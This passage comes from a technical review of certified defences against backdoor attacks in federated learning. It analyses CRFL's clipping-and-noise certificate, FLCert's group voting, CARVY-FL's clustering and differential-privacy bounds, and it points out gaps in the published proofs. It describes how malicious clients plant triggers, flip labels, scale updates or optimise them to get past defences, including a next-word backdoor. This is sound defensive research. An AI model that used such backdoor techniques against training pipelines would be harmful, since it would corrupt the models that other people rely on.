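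The table uses the same formula and vote shares with the default settings for all three datasets and equal client weights. EMNIST adds handwritten letters to the digits. LOAN contains records from the lender Lending Club, and the task is to predict a loan's status.

| Dataset | Clients | Local steps | Scaling | Poisoned share of a batch | $\rho$ in the attack round | Radius at shares 0.7 and 0.1 |
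|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 30 | 10 | 5% | 3 | 1.29 |
| EMNIST | 50 | 70 | 20 | 2.5% | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| LOAN | 20 | 143 | 10 | 5% | 2.15 | 0.34 |

LOAN has the smallest radius mainly because its clients take many more local steps, which gives the poisoned examples more time to act.

### What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues trained logistic regression on the three datasets and computed radii for 5,000 test images from MNIST and 10,000 test examples from each of the others. They divided the image datasets evenly among clients, while each LOAN client held the loans of one US state. The attackers stamped a pattern on images and relabelled them "0". On LOAN, they raised two features that count overdue accounts and relabelled the loans as outside the credit policy but fully paid.

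More training noise allowed the server to certify larger triggers, but it lowered the share of correct predictions more than any other factor did. The noise that the server added for the final vote lowered that share only slightly further. The certified radii shrank with more malicious clients, more poisoned examples or a larger scaling factor, and they grew with the number of clients, because each attacker then had a smaller weight. These results follow directly from the formula, so they test the calculation more than the method's protection.

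Using more noisy copies also gave larger radii, because the margin of error is smaller. With the default MNIST attack and a unanimous vote, the radius is at most 1.99 with 1,000 copies and 2.6 with 10,000. The timing of the attack made little difference once enough clean rounds had followed it. Certified accuracy was similar on triggered and clean inputs, as expected for a trigger of length 0.1, a tenth of one pixel's range.

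The largest radii came from replacing the plain average with RFA, a robust aggregation rule based on the geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. RFA gives an outlying update a very small weight $p$, and the formula gives a large radius when $p$ is small. Xie and colleagues suggest using the certified radius to compare aggregation rules.

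The honest updates cancel in the proof only if each client has the same weight in the clean and attacked runs. RFA computes the weights from the updates themselves, so changing the attacker's update also changes the honest clients' weights. The resulting difference may well be small, but the formula has no term for it, so the large radii under RFA are not proven.

### Image length, flipped labels and the scaled clean run

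The value of $L$ in the worked example comes from a lemma about logistic regression. Its proof scales every pixel to between 0 and 1, then assumes the whole image has length at most 1. At that scale, an all-white MNIST image has length 28 and a typical digit about 9.

The gradient for one example is the image multiplied by the prediction error, so a longer image produces a larger change. Repeating the argument for images of length up to $B$ gives $L = \sqrt{2} + B\rho/2$. This bound is slightly tighter than the published one when $B = 1$, but it grows with $B$. At $B = 9$, $L$ is about 15 instead of 4.12, and the radius falls from 1.29 to 0.36. At $B = 28$, the radius is 0.12, just above the size of the trigger in the experiments. These corrected radii are not in the paper.

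The lemma also assumes that the poisoned example keeps its label. Xie and colleagues state this and note that the constant could be worked out for changed labels too. But their attackers change the labels, and their experiments use the version for unchanged labels.

A flipped label changes the gradient by $\sqrt{2}$ times the image's length, whatever the size of the trigger. In the example, the vote lead allows a change of about 5.3 (4.12 × 1.29) per poisoned example. If every image had a length of at most 1, the flipped label would add up to 1.4 and the trigger up to 0.4, so the certificate would still hold. For a typical digit of length 9, the flipped label alone adds 12.7, more than twice the limit.

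A direct argument halves the bound on the drift in local training. This raises the tolerance to 10.6, which is still too low for the example's certificate to cover the relabelling that makes the attack a backdoor. Scaling all images to a length of at most 1 would fix this, but the model would then learn much more slowly at the same learning rate, and the trigger would have to be measured on the new scale.

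The proof also assumes that the malicious client multiplies its honest update by $\gamma$ in the clean run, as it does with its malicious update in the attacked run. Otherwise, the two updates would differ by much more than the effect of the trigger. Xie and colleagues argue that this assumption is harmless because scaling an honest update is just equivalent to giving that client a higher learning rate.

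This is true of the clean model's quality, but that model differs from the one the federation would have produced without the attack. The difference is $(\gamma - 1)p$, or 0.45, times the length of the client's honest update. The vote lead in the example allows a total shift of 0.0079, so an honest update longer than about 0.018 would exceed that limit. The certificate still guarantees agreement with a model trained only on clean data, but that model's training counts one client's update ten times in the attack round.

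### Whether more rounds enlarge the radius

Every factor $2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma) - 1$ is below 1, so Xie and colleagues conclude that the radius grows without limit as training continues. In their experiments, more rounds raised certified accuracy but not the largest radius. They attribute the lack of growth in the radius to numerical problems in computing $\Phi$.

Exact arithmetic would give the same result. With a clipping limit of 3 and noise of 0.01, the ratio $\rho/\sigma$ is 300, and the factor is less than 1 by only about $10^{-19{,}500}$. Shrinking the divergence by even 1% would take more than $10^{19{,}000}$ rounds. The clipping limit also rises during training, which pushes the factor even closer to 1.

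The paper recommends keeping the ratio below the threshold where the factor starts to matter. At a ratio of 2 the factor is 0.954, and 100 clean rounds would make the radius ten times larger. At a ratio of 3 the gain over 100 rounds is only 14%. But the noise has a length of $\sigma\sqrt{7{,}840}$, or about 89 standard deviations, so it would be about 44 times as long as the clipped weights at a ratio of 2 and 30 times as long at a ratio of 3. In the next round the server would clip this mostly random model back to the limit, making everything it had learned 30 to 44 times smaller, so the noise would erase the model along with the backdoor. This calculation and the one before it are not in the paper, but both follow from its published settings.

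The theorem also doesn't match how the vote is taken. The shrinking factor compares the distributions of models that training could produce over all possible sequences of noise. But the server trains only once and makes its 1,000 copies by adding noise to the resulting model. To use a factor well below 1, it would have to repeat the rounds after the attack for every copy, with new noise each time.

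This doesn't affect the published radii, because the factor is effectively 1 and the loss is convex. If both runs use the same batches and the same noise, neither honest training on a convex loss nor clipping moves the two models further apart, so the gap after the attack round still bounds the gap at the end. The standard formula for Gaussian noise from Cohen and colleagues also applies, and it gives a radius of 1.46 instead of 1.29 in the example.

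Clean rounds may still help in practice. Xie and colleagues trained a clean MNIST model and a backdoored one attacked in rounds 20, 40 and 60, and the distance between the two decreased in the rounds after each attack. At usable noise levels, however, this decrease does not give a larger certified radius under the theorem.

### Neural networks and repeated attacks

Unlike logistic regression, neural networks are not convex, so each local step can multiply the existing gap by up to $1 + \eta\beta$, where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the parameters. If $\eta\beta$ is 0.1, the bound on the drift over 30 steps is 2.7 times as large as the published one. If $\eta\beta$ is 1, the largest value the theorem allows, the bound is about 18 million times as large.

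Certifying a neural network would also require a value for $L$, and Xie and colleagues describe computing it efficiently as an open question. The argument for the single training run requires convexity too. A server can clip a neural network and add noise anyway, which may well weaken a backdoor, but the theorem gives no radius for the resulting model.

Repeated attacks are a separate problem because the two runs hold different models after the first attack, so the honest clients' updates no longer cancel in the next attack round. Xie and colleagues sketch an extension that would apply the theorem to each attack period in turn, starting each from the gap that the last one left. Since the shrinking factor is effectively 1, the gaps would at best add up, and twenty attack rounds would cut the MNIST radius from 1.29 to about 0.064.

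*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the only direct extension of the theorem up to 2026. Before clipping and adding noise, the server gives less weight to clients whose past updates resemble each other, on the assumption that attackers pursuing the same backdoor will send similar updates. It then takes a weighted geometric median of the updates. The reweighting may do little against a lone attacker, since there are no other attackers' updates for its own to resemble.

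Zhou and colleagues get a larger radius, but they use almost the same formula, replacing $p$ with the new weights. These weights also depend on what the attacker sends, and the formula again includes only the attackers' weights. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on loan records divided among 51 clients, one for each state in their data, using logistic regression and a single attack round. The method therefore doesn't extend CRFL to neural networks or repeated attacks.

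They report the radius of a whole model as the base-10 logarithm of the largest radius of any test input. A reported value of 1 would mean that the most secure prediction has a radius of 10, but would not show how many others come close.

Stronger attacks produce tiny radii. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) tested CRFL on three image datasets against malicious clients that optimise their updates to get past defences, with half of the client data poisoned. CRFL certified no test image against a trigger longer than 0.0035, which is less than one step on a single pixel's 256-level scale. The radii also shrank during training because the attack continued. CRFL's theorem does not cover optimised or continuing attacks, so these figures are not valid certificates, but they indicate roughly how small the formula's radii become when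 the attacker goes beyond the default settings.

CRFL remains in use as a defence without the certificate. *FedGraM* (2025), which concerns attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, describes it among the existing methods. Its formula for CRFL's clipping step mistakenly multiplies the model by $\lVert w\rVert/\rho$ instead of $\rho/\lVert w\rVert$, so it would shrink small models and leave large ones alone. The original paper and the code that Xie and colleagues released are better sources for reimplementing CRFL. The code has separate scripts for training, smoothing and certifying on each dataset.

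### The objection that one client is enough

Cao and colleagues compared CRFL with FLCert on five datasets. CRFL had the higher certified accuracy when no clients were malicious, but they reported that its certified accuracy was 0 on every dataset with a single malicious client.

The zero follows from their measure, which lets a malicious client change its data without limit, and no finite radius covers unlimited changes. It does not mean they found an attack that defeated every prediction. The figure is correct for a defender who fears a fully compromised client, but it doesn't measure how CRFL performs against a faint trigger.

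Xie and colleagues defend the narrower limit on practical grounds. An earlier version of the voting method needed hundreds of separately trained models, whereas CRFL trains one model under the standard protocol. Their certificate is also more detailed, because it relates the size of the trigger to the numbers of poisoned examples and malicious clients. They add that CRFL generally needs less noise than a strong differential privacy guarantee requires, so the model stays more accurate. In the later privacy paper, Xie and colleagues note that CRFL clips and adds noise without using the guarantees differential privacy would provide.

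These advantages hold if the attacker stays within the assumed limit. The server can control the clipping limit, the noise, the number of clients and, in principle, the weights, but not the attacker's settings. A defender who assumes a scaling factor ten times too small reports a radius ten times too large, and could not detect the error from the vote.

The narrower limit suits the hospital with a tampered batch of scans better, because an honest client does not scale its update. It removes the problem with the clean run and raises the tolerance in the MNIST example tenfold, to a gradient change of 53 per poisoned example. For images of typical length, replacing an example with any other image and label changes the gradient by at most 25, so the certificate for one round would cover any tampering with 5% of each batch, including relabelling. But tampered records stay in the hospital's dataset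 and enter every round, so the shifts add up, and the published bound would use up the vote lead after two rounds.

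## Certifying by voting among groups of clients

CRFL's proof covers only malicious clients that follow the assumed attack, whereas voting needs no assumption about what they do. The server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model with each group, and labels an input by a majority vote of the group models. A malicious client can send anything in every round, but it can corrupt only the models of the groups it belongs to.

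Cao and colleagues first published this scheme in 2021, using randomly drawn groups. It certified 88% of test images on MNIST with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious. Their 2022 version, FLCert, added fixed groups, which simplify the proof and usually need fewer votes.

### Fixed groups and the count of votes

FLCert assigns each client to one of $N$ groups with a hash function, which turns the client's user ID into a group number and always gives the same number for the same ID. The server then runs ordinary federated learning inside each group with fixed random seeds. The groups never exchange parameters, and the server can use any training algorithm, including plain federated averaging.

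Suppose that without an attack, $n_y$ models vote for the winning label $y$ on a given input and $n_z$ vote for the runner-up $z$. If $m$ clients become malicious, at least $N - m$ groups contain no malicious client, because each client belongs to only one group. Those groups have the same clients, data and seeds as before, so their models and votes stay the same.

For the other groups, the proof assumes the worst, which is that all $m$ models used to vote for $y$ and now vote for $z$. Each switch takes a vote from $y$ and gives one to $z$, so the lead shrinks by two. The label survives as long as $n_y - m$ still beats $n_z + m$. FLCert gives a tie to the label with the smaller index, so the certified security level is

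$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - \mathbb{1}[z < y]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The last term equals 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 500 models vote on a handwritten digit, with 355 votes for "7" and 145 for "1". The label "1" wins ties, so $m^*$ is (355 − 145 − 1)/2 rounded down, or 104. With 350 votes to 150, 100 malicious clients could force a tie at 250, which "1" would win, so $m^*$ would be 99.

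The proof also assumes that every malicious client is in a different group. Hashing would usually put some of them in the same group, so 100 malicious clients would reach only about 91 of 500 groups on average. Counting on this would be unwise, because an attacker who can register many fake clients could keep only those that land in separate groups.

Hashing also makes the groups uneven. With 1,000 clients and 500 groups, about 68 groups would receive no clients and about 135 would receive only one. When Nakada and colleagues reimplemented FLCert for comparison, they assigned one client to each group in advance to avoid empty groups.

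### Random groups and the confidence bound

In the other version of FLCert, each group is a random sample of $k$ clients, and a client can belong to several groups. Imagine training a model on every possible group of $k$ out of $n$ clients. If $m$ clients are malicious, the share of groups without any of them is $\binom{n-m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. All the other groups might switch from $y$ to $z$, so the label is safe if the vote shares satisfy

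$$p_y - p_z > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Cao and colleagues count about $1.73 \times 10^{13}$ possible groups of ten among 100 clients, far too many to train a model on each. The server therefore trains models on $N$ randomly drawn groups and treats their votes as a sample, as randomized smoothing does with noisy copies. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound a proportion, turns the number of votes for $y$ into a lower bound on the true share $p_y$ that holds with high confidence. The server takes one minus this lower bound as an upper bound on $p_z$, and abstains if the upper bound exceeds the lower bound.

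Cao and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that any certificate in the whole test set is wrong. With 10,000 test images, the allowed error probability for each image is one in ten million. At that level, the server needs at least 24 models to conclude that the true share is above one half, even if every model agrees.

Levine and Feizi faced the same choice for pooled data, where they developed their voting method from a randomized one. They argue that fixing the groups reduces certified accuracy only slightly. Fixed groups also give exact certificates from a finite number of models.

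### A worked case with 100 malicious clients in 1,000

Suppose there are 1,000 clients and 500 group models, with an average of two clients per group. If 100 clients are malicious, certification with fixed groups requires a lead of 200 votes, which is 40% of the total, or 201 votes if the runner-up wins ties.

With random pairs, 19.0% of all possible pairs include a malicious client, so the lead has to exceed 0.380. This is slightly lower than the requirement for fixed groups because some pairs contain two malicious clients, whereas in the fixed-group proof each one is in a different group. Even a unanimous vote can certify at most 250 malicious clients with fixed groups and 292 with random pairs.

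Sampling reverses this advantage at moderate numbers of malicious clients. The server would need about 398 of the 500 sampled models to agree to show, with the required confidence, that the true lead exceeds 0.380. Fixed groups can certify the same image with 350 votes to 150, or with 300 to 100 if the remaining votes go to other labels. Even a unanimous sample of 500 does not prove that all possible pairs would agree, which lowers the maximum for random pairs from 292 malicious clients to about 270.

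Random pairs do better only near that ceiling. For 250 malicious clients, fixed groups need all 500 votes and random pairs need about 494. These vote counts come from the formulas, but Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on MNIST and Reddit, where fixed groups had higher certified accuracy with few malicious clients and random groups had higher certified accuracy with many.

### What FLCert certified

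The best-known result comes from the setting in the example. With the MNIST training images spread evenly over 1,000 clients, fixed groups certified 81% of test images against 100 malicious clients. Each client held about 60 images, so a typical group model was trained on about 120. When Cao and colleagues gave the clients skewed mixtures of digits, certified accuracy against the same number of malicious clients reached at most 74%, even with long training.

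A single global model, which is equivalent to voting with only one model, had higher certified accuracy than FLCert when there were no malicious clients. With one malicious client, its certified accuracy was 0 on all five datasets, as was CRFL's.

The number of groups determines the highest certified security level, regardless of the number of clients. The table gives this maximum for fixed groups in the four main settings, assuming that the vote is unanimous and that the winning label also wins ties.

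| Dataset | Task | Clients | Groups | Ceiling | Share of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| HAR | activity from phone sensors | 30 | 15 | 7 | 23% |
| Reddit | next word in a post | 80,000 | 500 | 250 | 0.3% |

On CIFAR-10 and HAR (human activity recognition), random groups could not certify any prediction against even one malicious client. With only 20 models on CIFAR-10 and 15 on HAR, the confidence bound would force the server to abstain even on a unanimous vote. On HAR, which has 30 clients, each a person, 500 random pairs certified some predictions against up to 8 malicious clients, the theoretical maximum for pairs. But 30 clients form only 435 different pairs, so training one model on each pair would take fewer models and remove the need for a confidence bound.

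The Reddit ceiling of 0.3% is well above the 0.01% of clients (eight in 80,000) that Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed to control for their next-word backdoor. In FLCert, eight malicious clients can change at most eight of the 500 votes, so a lead of 17 votes is always enough to protect a prediction.

Cao and colleagues found similar certified accuracy on plain images and on images with a trigger, which they explain by saying that a small trigger barely affects a model that has never trained on it. This matters because a certificate on a triggered input guarantees only the label that honest group models would have given. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* states that, for pooled data, voting protects against backdoors if the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data. A sticker that covers half of a road sign could fool honest models too,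 and a certificate would then guarantee the wrong label.

Certified accuracy was similar whether the groups combined their clients' updates with the plain average, the trimmed mean or the median. It was lower with Krum, which keeps only one client's update per round and so learns a less accurate model. FLTrust, which uses 100 clean examples held by the server, did best when few clients were malicious.

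Cao and colleagues also tested FLCert against actual attacks on MNIST, using 200 groups. With few or no malicious clients, the single global model did about as well as FLCert or better. With more malicious clients, FLCert did better than the single model, except when both used FLTrust, which withstood these attacks with and without voting.

### What the tightness theorem leaves to gain

The proof assumes that a single malicious client can control its group's vote. This is pessimistic, but Cao and colleagues proved that no higher level can be certified without assuming more about training. For any number of malicious clients above the certified level, they construct a training algorithm that produces the known vote shares without an attack but a different answer or a tie under attack. The algorithm outputs the runner-up whenever a group contains a malicious client.

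Plain averaging comes close to this. A malicious client in a group of two can use model replacement to fully control its group's model, so the bound is probably nearly tight. The bound may be much looser for larger groups that use a robust aggregation rule.

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) provides evidence for this. In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation, for example which way to push a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The scheme hashes the agents into groups, trains one policy per group and takes the majority action. Its certification formula is the same as FLCert's. The main tests used five groups, and 9 of the 30 agents were malicious. With five groups, the formula can certify robustness against at most two malicious agents. With nine, on average fewer than one group would have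 no malicious agents.

The vote still held on the pole-balancing task when each of the five groups used FedPG-BR, a robust aggregation rule for reinforcement learning. A strong attack cut the reward of a single policy trained with that rule from 500 to 101, but the reward under voting stayed at 500. With plain averaging inside the groups, the vote remained vulnerable. Much of the protection must therefore have come from the robust rules, and the theorem does not account for their contribution. These attacks aimed to lower the reward in general, and Fang and colleagues leave backdoors for later work.

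Their paper also covers actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle, for which a majority vote makes no sense. The scheme then takes the geometric median of the $K$ groups' actions. With $m < K/2$ malicious agents, the result moves by at most

$$\frac{2w\,(K - m)}{K - 2m}$$

where $w$ is the largest distance between any group's action and the chosen action before the attack. With five groups, one malicious agent can shift the action by up to $2.7w$ and two by up to $6w$. This bounds the damage but doesn't guarantee the same action.

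A proof has to use information about how the individual models behave to certify more than the tightness theorem allows. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) does this for pooled data when the attacker can only change labels. Standard voting assumes that one changed label can flip a model's vote. The paper's method, EnsembleCert, instead computes how many labels the attacker must change to switch each model's vote to each other class. It then finds the combination of switches that overturns the ensemble's vote with the fewest changed labels, which is a version of the knapsack problem and quick to solve.

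On CIFAR-10, analysing ten models this way certified the median test image against up to 26.5% more changed labels than using 1,000 models under the standard assumption. The exact calculation relies on a theory of infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler kind of classifier.

The same idea would help in federated learning. In the earlier vote of 14 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 2 for "bird", five switched votes are enough to overturn the result if "truck" wins ties. If we could prove that each model keeps its vote with one malicious client in its group, the attacker would need two malicious clients to switch each vote, and the certified security level would rise from 4 to 9.

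Such a proof would have to bound how much arbitrary updates can affect the model's prediction for a particular photo over hundreds of rounds. Robust aggregation rules don't provide this because they bound only the effect on the model's parameters. EnsembleCert doesn't either, because it covers only changes to training labels, and a client that sends its own update can do more than that.

There may also be a limit to how much a better scheme could gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least $n$ examples to learn, a training set of $T$ examples can tolerate at most on the order of $T/n$ poisoned examples. If so, voting over separate parts of the data is optimal up to a constant factor, provided the group models learn from as few examples as possible. The conjecture concerns pooled data, but it suggests that the number of malicious clients a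 system can tolerate depends on how many clients are needed to train an adequate model.

Constant-factor improvements can still matter. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certificates from voting on pooled data by letting the models' training sets overlap in a fixed pattern. Because the pattern is fixed, the certificate stays exact, which it would not with random groups.

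### Uneven data shrinks the lead

Group models agree less when their clients hold different kinds of data. In the extreme case, each group is a single client that trains alone, and the server combines the clients' answers. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement for clients that won't share their models. Up to $f$ of the $n$ clients may return corrupted probabilities on each query, and the set of corrupted clients can change between queries.

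Their server takes a trimmed mean of the probabilities. They prove that the answer matches the honest average's unless the gap between the top two labels in that average is smaller than

$$2\,\sigma_x\left(\frac{\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_x$ measures the honest clients' disagreement about the input as the standard deviation of their probabilities for the most disputed label. With 17 clients and four corrupted, the guarantee requires a gap of at least $5.6\,\sigma_x$. If the honest average gives "car" 0.7 and "truck" 0.2, $\sigma_x$ must be below about 0.09. The formula uses only the honest answers, which the server can't separate from the corrupted ones, so it describes the system's expected error but can't certify a live query.

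Dhasade and colleagues exclude FLCert because it assumes fixed client identities or some control over training. The counting argument still applies to a plain majority vote on each query, since four corrupted answers change at most four votes. But clients trained only on their own data may rarely agree.

Nakada and colleagues study how uneven data affects groups of several clients. Their main setting has 100 clients, divided into five types of 20 clients each. The first type holds only images of the digits 0 and 1, the second only 2 and 3, and so on. FLCert hashes these clients into 20 groups of about five.

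The chance that a given group receives no client of a particular type is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. About seven of the 20 group models have therefore been trained without any 7s and will almost certainly misclassify a photo of a 7. Even if the other 13 models are all correct, their lead is only about six votes if the seven wrong models choose the same label, which is enough to withstand three malicious clients. The lead is up to 12 votes if the wrong models all choose different labels.

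Grouping similar clients together, a common remedy for uneven data, makes voting worse. Each group then has data for only two digits, so only four of the 20 groups can train a model that recognises a 7. In the experiments, certified accuracy without any malicious clients was 26.7% with groups of similar clients and 89.7% with hashed groups.

*CARVY-FL*, proposed by Nakada and colleagues, instead mixes the types within each group. Every client first trains the initial model for one pass over its data and sends the update to the server. The server compresses the updates to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they differ most. It then clusters them with X-means, which also determines the number of clusters. Clients with the same digits should end up in the same cluster.

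The server then shuffles each cluster and assigns one client from each to the first group, another from each to the second, and so on. The number of groups equals the size of the largest cluster. Each group trains with SCAFFOLD, a variant of federated averaging that corrects for clients with different data pulling the model in different directions. Every method in the comparison used SCAFFOLD.

Mixing is meant to increase the vote margin, which Nakada and colleagues define as the number of votes for the correct label minus the number for the most popular wrong label. They subtract 1 more if the wrong label wins ties. A prediction counts towards certified accuracy against $m$ malicious clients if its margin is at least $2m$.

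With 50 training images per client on MNIST, *CARVY-FL* kept certified accuracy above 80% with up to five malicious clients and above 60% with nine. Nine is nearly the most that 20 models can certify, so most images must have received an almost unanimous vote. Hashed groups stayed above 80% with up to two malicious clients, but fell below 60% at four and below 20% at six. *CARVY-FL* also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 1 point over ten runs, while that of hashed groups reached about 10 points with four malicious clients.

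Cao and colleagues found that the choice of hash seed made little difference, but they tested 500 groups and data spread less unevenly across clients. With 20 groups and clients that each hold only two digits, the random assignment of clients to groups matters much more.

In attack tests with 500 images per client, one to three malicious clients were enough to make a single global model give the target label to nearly all triggered images. With six malicious clients, *CARVY-FL* had a lower attack success rate than hashed groups, by about 15% on MNIST and 10% on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small clothing images. With eight, the reductions were about 50% and 40%. With 10 or 11, it sometimes did worse than hashed groups. Nakada and colleagues placed *CARVY-FL*'s malicious clients in as many different groups as possible, so ten of them reached half the groups, while hashing put ten in 8.7 groups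 on average.

On Fashion-MNIST, X-means put clients of different types in the same cluster in one of ten runs with 50 images per client and one of ten with 500, which produced 25 groups instead of 20. The spread of certified accuracy across runs rose to 15.0 and 13.3 points, respectively, larger than with hashed groups. The failed runs still certified more than hashed groups did, though there were only two.

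All this evidence comes from data that suits the clustering step particularly well, because each client holds exactly two classes and the types do not overlap. Nakada and colleagues leave milder kinds of unevenness to future work.

### Whether the proof holds when updates decide the groups

The fixed-group proof works only if a malicious client cannot move honest clients between groups. Grouping clients by hashed ID ensures this. Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the same precaution for pooled data by sorting the training examples without using their labels, so an attacker who changes labels cannot change how the data is divided.

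*CARVY-FL* groups clients by their updates, including those sent by malicious clients. Nakada and colleagues list this as a disadvantage compared with hashing, because an attacker could manipulate its update to influence which cluster it joins. They add that certified accuracy covers any placement of the malicious clients. But the attacker can also change the placement of the honest clients, which the proof does not account for. The argument that follows is not in their paper.

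Suppose clusters A and B each contain 20 clients, and one malicious client in A sends an update that resembles those in B. Cluster A now has 19 members and B has 21, so there are 21 groups instead of 20. If the malicious client would have been first in A's shuffled order, the other 19 all move up one place, so each of the first 19 groups receives a different client from A than in the clean run, and the twentieth receives none. The shuffle can cause further changes, because the same random seed generally gives a different order for a list of a different length.

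A single malicious client could therefore change the membership of all 20 groups. No group is then certain to cast the same vote as in the clean run, so the proof guarantees nothing, even against one client. The published certified accuracy for *CARVY-FL* holds only if all clients behave honestly until the grouping step is finished.

This gap in the proof may not be a practical weakness. The rearranged groups would still contain mostly honest clients of nearly every type, and their models would probably vote much as before. An attacker might do more damage by disrupting the clustering itself. The number of groups equals the size of the largest cluster, so if a malicious update led X-means to put all the honest clients in one cluster, nearly every group would have a single client. When Nakada and colleagues tested 100 groups of one client each, they could certify almost no predictions. Whether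 a malicious update could cause this is an open question, but the failures on Fashion-MNIST occurred without any attacker.

A weaker guarantee still holds if we compare the deployed system with one in which the same groups the server formed had trained honestly. At most $m$ groups differ between the two, so a lead of $2m$ votes in the deployed system (ignoring ties) proves that they make the same prediction. Honest training puts no backdoor into any group, however the groups were chosen, so a certificate computed on the deployed system still rules out the backdoor's influence on that prediction. But the attacker may have made the groups worse, so the guarantee doesn't tell us how many predictions will have such a lead during an attack. The 80% with five malicious clients is therefore not a proven lower bound on accuracy.

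The full proof would apply if the groups were based on information that malicious clients can't change. Hospitals in a research network, for example, could agree on fixed groups before training, using each hospital's known specialities. A hospital with unusual data would then affect only its own group. A phone service with open registration has no such information about its users, so hashed IDs remain safer there, even though they certify fewer predictions when the data is uneven.

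## Certifying through differential privacy

Voting confines each malicious client to one group's model, whereas differential privacy lets all the clients train one shared model and limits how much any of them can change it, whatever updates they send and however many rounds they join. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, and Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri already use it for that. Xie and colleagues' follow-up to CRFL, *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turns it into a certificate that assumes much less about the attacker than CRFL's does. But the certificate applies to the average answer of many training runs, and in the experiments it covered only a handful of malicious clients.

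### Limiting what one participant can change

Differentially private training is random. The same data can produce many different models, some more likely than others. The definition compares two datasets, $d$ and $d'$, that differ in one participant's contribution. A training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible models,

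$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(d) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(d') \in E] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.11, so one participant can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 11% of its value, plus the small term $\delta$.

A participant can be a client or a single training example. In client-level privacy, which Xie and colleagues call user-level, the two datasets differ by all of one client's data. In example-level privacy, they differ by one example.

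The definition makes it hard for anyone who sees the model to tell whether a particular person took part. It also limits poisoning, because $E$ can be any set of models, including all those that label a certain photo of a green car "bird". Suppose honest training produces such a model 2% of the time. With client-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one malicious client can raise this to at most 3.3%, plus $\delta$. The inequality holds whatever the client did, whether it flipped labels, added triggers or sent arbitrary updates.

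### How the server limits each client

In client-level training, the server shortens each update that exceeds a length limit $S$, adds up the results, adds noise to the sum and then averages:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i} \mathrm{Clip}(\Delta_i, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 S^2 I)\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of clients selected for the round and $\Delta_i$ is client $i$'s update. The server clips each update to length at most $S$, so a client cannot contribute more than that by multiplying its update by 50. The noise is proportional to $S$. CRFL clips the averaged model instead of each update, so its noise does not provide the differential privacy guarantee.

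The guarantee also covers the effect of a poisoned update on honest clients in later rounds, because the privacy bound on any one client's contribution holds in each round whatever model the round starts from. The privacy loss accumulates over the rounds, and with good accounting methods $\varepsilon$ grows roughly with the square root of their number. Selecting clients at random for each round reduces the loss further, since a client contributes nothing to rounds it is not selected for.

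### From ε to a number of malicious clients

Let $F_c$ be the average confidence that the model gives to class $c$ on a given input, taken over all the models that training could produce. The certified prediction is the class with the highest $F_c$. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, its average obeys the same differential privacy inequality as a probability. If we ignore $\delta$, one malicious client can lower the winner's average by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same factor. For $k$ malicious clients, the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

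The winner $A$ stays ahead of the runner-up $B$ as long as $F_A e^{-k\varepsilon} > F_B e^{k\varepsilon}$. Solving for $k$, with $\delta$ included, gives the first guarantee of Xie and colleagues, certified prediction. The prediction stays the same for every $k$ below

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1) + \delta}{F_B\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1) + \delta}$$

If the average confidence is 0.8 for "car" and 0.1 for "bird", and $\delta$ is negligible, then $K$ is $(\ln 8)/(2\varepsilon)$, or about $1.04/\varepsilon$.

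| $\varepsilon$ | $K$ | Malicious clients covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, one malicious client could lower "car" to 0.29 and raise "bird" to 0.27, so "car" would still win narrowly. With two malicious clients, the proof no longer rules out a win for "bird".

A larger $\delta$ lowers the maximum $K$, even for a model that is always certain. The MNIST experiments used $\delta = 0.0029$. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$, setting $F_A = 1$ and $F_B = 0$ gives $K = 4.5$, so the formula could not certify any image against more than four malicious clients.

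The formula also doesn't specify what counts as one change. The noise is proportional to $S$, the most a client can move the sum by joining or leaving. An existing client that turns malicious can replace an update of length $S$ with one of the same length in the opposite direction, which moves the sum by $2S$. This is equivalent to one client leaving and another joining, or two changes, but Xie and colleagues count it as one. At $K = 10.4$, the certificate would then cover ten new fake clients but only five existing clients that turn malicious. If this correction, which is not in their paper, is right, the numbers of malicious clients in their experiments should be halved.

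### A floor under the attacker's loss

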